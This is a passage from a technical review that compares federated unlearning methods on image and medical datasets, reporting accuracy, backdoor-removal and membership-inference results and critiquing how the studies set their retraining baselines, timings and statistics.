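| Yin and colleagues | Exact, for examples | Any loss |
| FedShard | Exact, if the server also repeats its grouping decisions | Any loss |
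| Wu and colleagues | Certified, for clients or examples | Strongly convex, or convex with an added penalty |

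## Accuracy and forgetting results across datasets

Accuracy figures from different studies can't be ranked together, even on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model scores 79.6% in a study with five similar clients and 74.93% in one with ten moderately different clients. In a third study, with 64 clients, it scores 86.93% or 55.28% depending on how the data are split. An unlearned model with 57% accuracy could therefore be slightly better than retraining or almost 30 points worse. Scores are comparable only within a study, and the most important comparison is with the retrained model.

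### Five similar clients

The five-client tests by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues allow a direct comparison of the unlearning methods. The client with the backdoor left after 100 rounds. Unlearning took ten rounds and recovery took 30. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the original model had 76.5% clean accuracy and a 98.4% backdoor success rate.

| Method | Clean accuracy, before recovery | Backdoor success, before recovery | Clean accuracy, after recovery | Backdoor success, after recovery | Seconds to unlearn |
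|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 79.9% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 48.8% | 1,619 |
| Projected ascent | 56.7% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 10.0% | 331 |
| FedEraser | 40.1% | 5.9% | 80.3% | 10.2% | 1,494 |
| Random labels | 70.3% | 12.7% | 80.6% | 9.3% | 1,972 |
| Retraining | 79.6% | 9.5% | 79.6% | 10.1% | 10,893 |

Before recovery, clean accuracy differs by almost 40 points between the best and worst unlearning methods. After recovery, the four methods are within 0.6 points of each other, and only continued training still leaves a strong backdoor. The methods' ranking before recovery depends on the dataset. Projected ascent kept more accuracy than FedEraser on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST its accuracy fell to 39.5%, compared with 92.4% for FedEraser.

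The timing of the request changed the ranking too. Projected ascent was the fastest method that worked when the request came after 100 rounds of training, but when it came after 20, the backdoor returned. FedEraser and random labels still worked after 20 rounds, but took 1,984 and 1,305 seconds, compared with 2,186 for retraining. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues recommend plain retraining in that case. With only two unlearning rounds, FedEraser was the only one of the four methods that still removed the backdoor, in 119 seconds. It starts again from the untrained model, so a backdoor has little to survive in after two rounds, and most of the retraining happens in the 30 recovery rounds that follow.

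The reported times seem to exclude recovery. Retraining took about 109 seconds per round, so 30 recovery rounds would take about 3,270 seconds, ten times the total time reported for projected ascent. Including these rounds would cut projected ascent's speedup over retraining from 33-fold to about threefold, and FedEraser's from 7.3-fold to 2.3-fold.

### One or five of 20 clients leave

Wang and colleagues tested FUPareto in a federation of 20 clients, from which one or five left. They trained the original model for 2,000 rounds and allowed 200 for unlearning and recovery together. They again used a backdoor to test forgetting. These are the CIFAR-100 results before recovery, with a variant of ResNet-18. The spread, in brackets, is the standard deviation of accuracy across retained clients, in percentage points.

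| Method | Retained accuracy, one leaves | Backdoor success | Retained accuracy, five leave | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.0% (4.9) | 51.7% | 39.5% (3.4) | 64.1% |
| Retraining | 32.8% (4.9) | 0.5% | 31.5% (3.5) | 0.5% |
| FedEraser | 13.7% (3.0) | 0.7% | 14.3% (4.1) | 0.9% |
| Projected ascent | 30.8% (6.4) | 0.0% | 32.7% (7.0) | 11.6% |
| FedOSD | 46.9% (5.4) | 1.0% | 43.2% (4.0) | 5.6% |
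| FUPareto | 47.5% (4.8) | 0.3% | 46.0% (4.1) | 1.8% |

The other two datasets were Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The experiments on both used small convolutional networks. Each table cell shows retained accuracy followed by backdoor success.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST, one leaves | Fashion-MNIST, five leave | Traffic signs, one leaves | Traffic signs, five leave |
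|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.1% / 92.1% | 85.4% / 84.0% | 98.8% / 75.1% | 96.1% / 43.3% |
| Retraining | 77.0% / 0.1% | 77.1% / 0.3% | 86.1% / 0.4% | 85.9% / 0.3% |
| FedEraser | 60.4% / 0.2% | 62.9% / 0.2% | 24.5% / 0.0% | 24.5% / 2.0% |
| Projected ascent | 71.6% / 2.0% | 60.8% / 28.8% | 98.5% / 43.1% | 92.5% / 9.3% |
| FedOSD | 83.7% / 0.4% | 86.1% / 3.4% | 98.6% / 0.8% | 95.3% / 4.7% |
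| FUPareto | 85.1% / 0.1% | 88.4% / 0.5% | 98.9% / 0.6% | 94.0% / 1.7% |

FedOSD and FUPareto's lead of 6.7 to 14.7 points over retraining may be exaggerated, because the retrained models are suspiciously weak. On traffic signs, retraining without one of the 20 clients lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, far more than losing about a twentieth of the data should. Removing five clients instead of one made almost no further difference on any of the three datasets. A 200-round limit on retraining would explain both results, as it would the CIFAR-100 loss discussed earlier, but the experimental settings don't state one. FedEraser, which also starts from an untrained model, has the lowest accuracy in nearly every column. FedOSD and FUPareto start from the original model and so keep the benefit of its 2,000 rounds of training.

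The table therefore gives good evidence that FedOSD and FUPareto preserve the original model's accuracy while removing a backdoor, but almost no evidence that they are more accurate than a fully retrained model.

Concurrent requests made forgetting harder for most methods. With five departing clients, FedOSD's backdoor success rose to between 3.4% and 5.6%, and FUPareto's to between 0.5% and 1.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor success of FUGAS, which looks for updates that help every client, rose from 1.0% to 33.8%. Its retained accuracy was 85.4%, the same as the original model's, so it had preserved the retained clients' accuracy by leaving much of the backdoor in place. Forgetting did not get harder for some methods on the traffic signs, but the original backdoor there was also much weaker with five departing clients than with one.

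Retained accuracy can also vary between clients. On Fashion-MNIST with one client leaving, the spread was 10.1 points in the original model, 9.1 with FUPareto, 17.5 after retraining and 26.6 after projected ascent. A small spread can mean that a model is poor for every client, as with FedEraser, which has the smallest spread on CIFAR-100. For FedAU, another of the methods tested, the printed results on traffic signs are an average of 94.4% and a spread of 30.8 points. One of these values must be wrong, because the spread can't exceed about 24 points with that average.

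### Sixty-four clients with uneven labels

Nguyen and Pham compared PDF with retraining and seven other methods in a federation of 64 clients. One client with false labels left after 150 rounds. They measured retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both with a ResNet-18.

| Method | Client updates after the request | CIFAR-10, alpha 0.1 | CIFAR-10, alpha 1 | CIFAR-100, alpha 0.1 | CIFAR-100, alpha 1 |
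|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 9,450 | 55.28% | 86.93% | 55.17% | 58.92% |
| PDF ($\beta=0.9$) | 500 | 57.10% | 84.08% | 49.13% | 54.21% |
| FOUL | 1,280 | 52.10% | 82.65% | 42.22% | 39.81% |
| FUSED | small adapters only | 49.85% | 83.56% | 36.34% | 31.83% |
| GDFA | about 7 | 38.61% | 69.34% | 42.15% | 47.50% |
| Exact-Fun | about 2,330 | 23.10% | 52.40% | 16.98% | 23.80% |
| FedEraser | about 236 | 9.68% | 24.67% | 3.98% | 9.10% |
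| CONDA | 0 | 14.68% | 9.01% | 4.35% | 2.12% |

The second column is calculated from the reported data traffic. The original training transferred 214.73 gigabytes over 2,400 client updates, or about 89 megabytes per update, and dividing each method's additional traffic by this figure gives its number of updates. Retraining used almost four times as many updates as the original training, so this retrained model was not undertrained.

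PDF comes closest to the retrained model overall, but most of the ranking below it depends on the dataset. FUSED leads GDFA by more than 11 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by more than five on CIFAR-100. Exact-Fun is much less accurate than PDF despite using almost five times as many updates.

Reducing alpha from 1 to 0.1 lowers the retrained model's accuracy by 31.65 points on CIFAR-10 but only 3.75 on CIFAR-100. The number of classes may explain this difference. When alpha is 0.1 in the usual form of the split, each client's data are about as concentrated as if the client held two equally common classes on CIFAR-10, or ten on CIFAR-100. A client with two classes can lower its loss by always predicting one of them, while a client with ten has to learn features that tell them apart. The same alpha can therefore make the problem much harder on one dataset than on another.

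On Fashion-MNIST with an alpha of 1, by contrast, PDF, FUSED, FOUL, CONDA and FedRecovery all score between 89.3% and 89.7%, within about a point of retraining's 90.45%. On CIFAR-10 with the same alpha, CONDA falls to 9.01%. A good result on an easy dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do on a harder one.

The methods rank differently on forgetting accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an alpha of 0.1, the retrained model scores 6.93%, FUSED 6.14%, FOUL 1.86% and PDF 0.39%. FUSED is therefore closer to the retrained model than FOUL or PDF, but it ranks near the bottom if lower scores count as better.

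### Ordinary clients and memorised examples

The target clients in the experiments so far had backdoors or false labels. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* instead removes one ordinary client out of ten, and repeats the runs. It gives each of that client's examples a memorisation score, which is high if the original model classifies the example correctly but models retrained without the client usually don't. It then tests the most memorised examples separately.

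These are the results for CIFAR-100 with an alpha of 0.5. FedMemPrune, the paper's own method, resets the weights that the retained clients' updates change least and then trains the model on those clients' data. NoT flips the signs of some of the model's weights before further training.

| Method | Accuracy on the most memorised 5% | Accuracy on all target data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
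| Retraining | 21.74% | 61.30% | 63.89% |
| FedMemPrune | 27.25% | 60.37% | 62.99% |
| FedRecovery | 42.90% | 60.93% | 48.02% |
| NoT | 46.96% | 63.40% | 57.06% |
| Projected ascent | 50.87% | 64.08% | 61.92% |
| FedOSD | 56.09% | 61.53% | 59.59% |

FedOSD's accuracy on the client's most memorised examples is 34 points higher than the retrained model's, the largest error in the table. Its accuracy on the client's data as a whole is within a quarter of a point of the retrained model's, which alone would suggest almost perfect forgetting. FedOSD also loses 4.3 points of test accuracy. It had removed backdoors almost completely in tests by Pan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, but that success did not carry over to an ordinary client's rarest examples.

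The 34-point gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The score selects examples that retrained models get wrong, so if the same models supply the reference accuracy, it will be lower than a fresh retrained model's. The reference accuracy also has a large standard deviation across runs, at 9.33 points. The comparison between unlearning methods doesn't have this problem, and FedMemPrune is clearly ahead in that comparison.

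FedMemPrune's results also show a trade-off between forgetting and time. Further training without a reset left large gaps on the memorised examples. Resetting 40% of the weights came close to retraining in about half the time. Resetting 60% or more caused too much forgetting, and the method's running time and behaviour approached those of retraining.

### Images from different sources

A Dirichlet split gives clients different proportions of classes, but all the images come from one dataset. Huang and colleagues argue that real clients also hold different kinds of images, for example when one scans documents and another photographs them. In their tests on photographs, five clients held small CIFAR images and five held larger ImageNet images of the same classes. The first client asked the federation to forget one class, and only that client retrained.

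| Classes and measure | Original | Delete and retrain | Random labels | Zero the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 classes, overall accuracy | 90.88% | 88.46% | 88.62% | 73.66% |
| 9 classes, forgotten class at the first client | 94.33% | 82.77% | 83.67% | 7.94% |
| 65 classes, overall accuracy | 69.46% | 72.99% | 69.90% | 60.31% |
| 65 classes, forgotten class at the first client | 62.86% | 45.71% | 51.43% | 0.00% |

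With nine classes, random labels gave almost the same result as deletion, but with 65 classes their result was weaker. As in the earlier digit tests, neither result can serve as a baseline for complete forgetting.

Some changes in accuracy had little to do with forgetting. In the digit tests, three clients held images from USPS, a collection of handwritten postal digits. The original model recognised only 26% to 29% of their zeros. After another client gave its own zeros random labels, this rose to between 89% and 91%. Random labels can't have taught the model what a zero looks like, so the new training must have changed the model in some other way that suited these clients. In the test with 65 classes, one uninvolved client's accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 33.33% to 66.67% after deletion. Huang and colleagues suggest that unlearning can regularise the model, but the same percentages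 would also result if the client had only three images of that class and the model recognised two instead of one.

### An independent benchmark on medical data

Most comparisons come from researchers with a method of their own. Chen and Shu (2026) did not present one in *Lethe*, but tested 12 methods on 16 medical datasets, with ordinary clients and three random seeds. For the main image-classification tests, they divided each dataset among 20 clients with an alpha of 0.1 and trained a small network for 150 rounds. They then ran each method for five passes of unlearning, followed by five rounds of recovery.

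These results are for images of blood cells. FedQUIT trains the model to imitate the original model's predictions with the correct class suppressed. The membership attack is calibrated for each example, and the speed-up covers only the unlearning step.

| Method | Forgetting accuracy | Retained accuracy | Membership AUC | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.5% | 64.2% | – | – |
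| Retraining | 40.7% | 60.4% | – | 1 |
| FedEraser | 44.5% | 65.1% | 0.557 | 0.6 |
| FedRecovery | 42.2% | 61.5% | 0.572 | 14.9 |
| PUF | 46.2% | 64.1% | 0.549 | 22.4 |
| FUSED | 48.9% | 66.3% | 0.516 | 100.9 |
| FedQUIT | 35.0% | 61.4% | 0.455 | 24.5 |
| FedCARE | 25.5% | 56.3% | 0.461 | 30.4 |
| Projected ascent | 10.8% | 17.7% | – | 25.1 |

FUSED has the highest retained accuracy in the table, but it classifies the target client's images as accurately as the original model does, so by this measure it has forgotten nothing. PUF closed only 29% of the gap between the original and retrained models' forgetting accuracy, compared with 95% in its developers' own non-IID tests on CIFAR-100. Both methods did better on organ scans, where the original model scored 14.8% on the target client's data, the retrained model 8.1%, FUSED 7.8% and PUF 8.2%.

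Chen and Shu count FedQUIT and FedCARE as matching the retrained model on membership inference, with attack AUCs of 0.455 and 0.461. But reversing the attack's rule turns these into 0.545 and 0.539, about the same as PUF's 0.549. On the other three datasets in this group, all the methods with reported scores came within 0.02 of 0.5.

FedQUIT clearly over-forgot on photographs from inside the digestive tract. Its model correctly classified none of the departed client's images, while the retrained model correctly classified 75.9%. FedQUIT also lost 9.3 points of retained accuracy.

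The effect of the split depended on the method. On tissue slides with an alpha of 0.1, FedCARE's retained accuracy was 21.5%, compared with 55.3% for retraining. With an alpha of 1, FedCARE reached 62.7% and retraining 63.0%. Plain gradient ascent stayed below 12% at every alpha. In a test on lymph-node images split naturally among five hospitals, FedRecovery and FedQUIT came within one percentage point of the retrained model's 68.7% on retained data, while plain gradient ascent scored 50.3%.

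The benchmark also covers tasks other than classification. On one polyp-outlining dataset, the original model scored 0.570 on the departed client's images and the retrained model scored 0.557, where 1 is perfect overlap with the true outline. By this measure there was almost nothing to forget, and even gradient ascent matched the retrained model. But the membership attack reached an AUC of 0.769 against gradient ascent and 0.770 against FedRecovery, compared with 0.505 against FedEraser, which had practically retrained the model.

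Three of the datasets consist of text questions about medical images. On the first, VQA-RAD, retraining lowered accuracy on the departed client's questions from 49% to 23.5%, and the unlearning methods ended between 15.7% and 24.2%. Their retained accuracy was 47.6% to 49.4%, close to the retrained model's 48.5%. Chen and Shu take this as agreement with retraining. However, projected ascent and NoT both scored 15.7% on the departed client's questions and 47.6% on retained accuracy, and their retained accuracy did not vary across the three seeds. That would happen if both models gave the same single answer to every question. If so, the retrained model is less than a point better than a constant answer, and matching its accuracy is weak evidence of agreement with retraining.

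A test on 3D scans of lung nodules has the same weakness. Every model, including the original, scored 100% on the target client and 79% on the others. On 3D organ scans, however, retraining reached 31% retained accuracy, while the other methods all stayed between 13% and 18%.

Chen and Shu conclude that the difficulty of a request matters more than the choice of method, because all the methods that avoid heavy damage score about the same. The blood-cell results support the claim about difficulty better than the claim about similar scores, since those methods differ by 23 points in forgetting accuracy. The statistical test behind the conclusion ranks 12 methods by retained accuracy on four datasets. If each dataset counts once, two methods would need average ranks more than eight places apart to differ significantly, so the test could miss large differences.

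### When a method scores above retraining

A retrained model is the reference for forgetting, but an unlearned model can be more accurate than the retrained one. This can happen for several reasons, only some of which count in the unlearned model's favor.

Too little retraining probably explains the unlearned model's lead over the retrained model in the tests by Wang and colleagues. It can't explain PDF's lead of 1.82 points on CIFAR-10 with an alpha of 0.1, because the retrained model there had about 19 times as many client updates. PDF trains only clients whose past updates agreed with the global model, which may reduce the harm that very uneven data do to averaging. But chance is an equally good explanation. Nguyen and Pham tested three values of $\beta$ in six settings, and only one of the 18 results beat the retrained model. In the benchmark by Chen and Shu, the retrained model's retained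 accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 3.0 points.

Incomplete forgetting can also raise accuracy if the target client's data were useful, because the model keeps some of their benefit. This may have happened with FUSED on the blood cell data. The effect can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In the five-client study, every method ended 0.4 to 1.0 points above retraining in accuracy, including both continued training, which kept half the backdoor, and FedEraser, which had restarted from untrained weights.

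### Why FedEraser's scores differ so much

FedEraser ranks among the best methods in some studies and among the worst in others. Much of this difference comes from how much computation each study gives it.

| Study and data | Work compared with retraining | FedEraser's accuracy | Retrained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Shu, blood cells | 1.7 times the time | 65.1% | 60.4% |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 25% of the time | 56.2% | 56.7% |
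| Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 before recovery | 14% of the time | 40.1% | 79.6% |
| Nguyen and Pham, CIFAR-10, alpha 0.1 | 2.5% of the client updates | 9.68% | 55.28% |

FedEraser does better than retraining when it takes longer, matches it in a quarter of the time, and does no better than guessing with 2.5% of the updates. The 236 updates in the last row would be consistent with replaying 15 of the 150 original rounds, but Liu, Ma and colleagues replayed every second round.

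The number of updates doesn't fully explain FedEraser's accuracy. With the same 236 updates, it reached 76.42% on Fashion-MNIST with an alpha of 1, which is 84% of the retrained model's accuracy, compared with 18% of the retrained model's accuracy on the very uneven CIFAR-10 data. Easier data need less training, and clients with similar data disturb the replay less. Researchers proposing a rival method also have less reason to tune FedEraser's interval than their own method's settings, and none of the three later studies reports tuning it.

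Other methods also do better in their developers' own tests. *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation* tests FOUL on clients split by visual style, such as photographs and sketches, and reports retained accuracy above the retrained model's on one dataset. With the label splits used by Nguyen and Pham, FOUL's retained accuracy was below the retrained model's in every setting, by up to 19 points. FOUL works by changing style-specific features, and splitting one photograph collection by label does not give clients different styles. *FedCARE* used ten clients for its own tests, but in the medical benchmark the method became unstable when each client had fewer examples.

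FedRecovery's results vary for a different reason. It did well on the medical data, where the noise was only 1% of each layer's variation and five rounds of recovery followed. This is much gentler than setting the noise to guarantee forgetting, so FedRecovery may have achieved good accuracy by giving up that guarantee.

### What unlearning saves

The largest reported speed-ups exclude the time spent on recovery, which the accuracy figures depend on. In the medical benchmark, five recovery rounds take about a thirtieth as long as 150 rounds of retraining, so even a method that unlearned instantly would be at most about 30 times as fast as retraining overall. Including recovery lowers FUSED's speed-up on blood cells from 101-fold to about 23-fold and PUF's from 22-fold to about 13-fold.

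The retraining baseline matters as much. If retraining used only 16 clients per round, as the original training did, PDF would need about a fifth as many client updates as retraining, instead of a nineteenth, but nobody has measured how accurate a model retrained that way would be. FedMemPrune, whose results on memorised examples were closest to those of retraining, was only about twice as fast as retraining.

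If a client asks to be forgotten early in training, unlearning may not save any time over retraining. In the five-client study, retraining after 20 rounds took less time than the 30 recovery rounds would have taken.

### Gaps in the comparisons

Only the medical benchmark and the memorisation study report how accuracy varies across runs. Nguyen and Pham give one figure per setting. Wang and colleagues report the spread across clients rather than across runs, which doesn't show whether FUPareto's 0.6-point lead over FedOSD on CIFAR-100 would hold with another seed.

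Most target clients are also unusual by design. *f-FUM* (2026) follows the common practice of corrupting 66% of the target client's data in a federation of five clients and 80% in a federation of ten. Its tests with clean data remove only a small share of each client's data, such as 2%. By contrast, a hospital that leaves a federation withdraws all its data, nearly all of which is correct.

The networks in these comparisons are small. The largest image model is a ResNet-34. In the stronger question-answering model, the clients train 11.6 million parameters while the language component stays frozen. None of the comparisons involves removing a client from a federation that trains a large language model.

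Most studies report only one setting for each method, which is not enough to compare their trade-offs. When five clients left the traffic-sign federation, FedOSD had 95.3% retained accuracy and 4.7% backdoor success, while FUPareto had 94.0% and 1.7%, so neither was better on both measures. With a wider search for step sizes, FUPareto reached 96.0% and 1.3%, which is better than FedOSD on both, but the table has only one setting for FedOSD. A full comparison would vary each method's forgetting strength at a fixed amount of work and plot retained accuracy against the distance from the retrained model's forgetting score.
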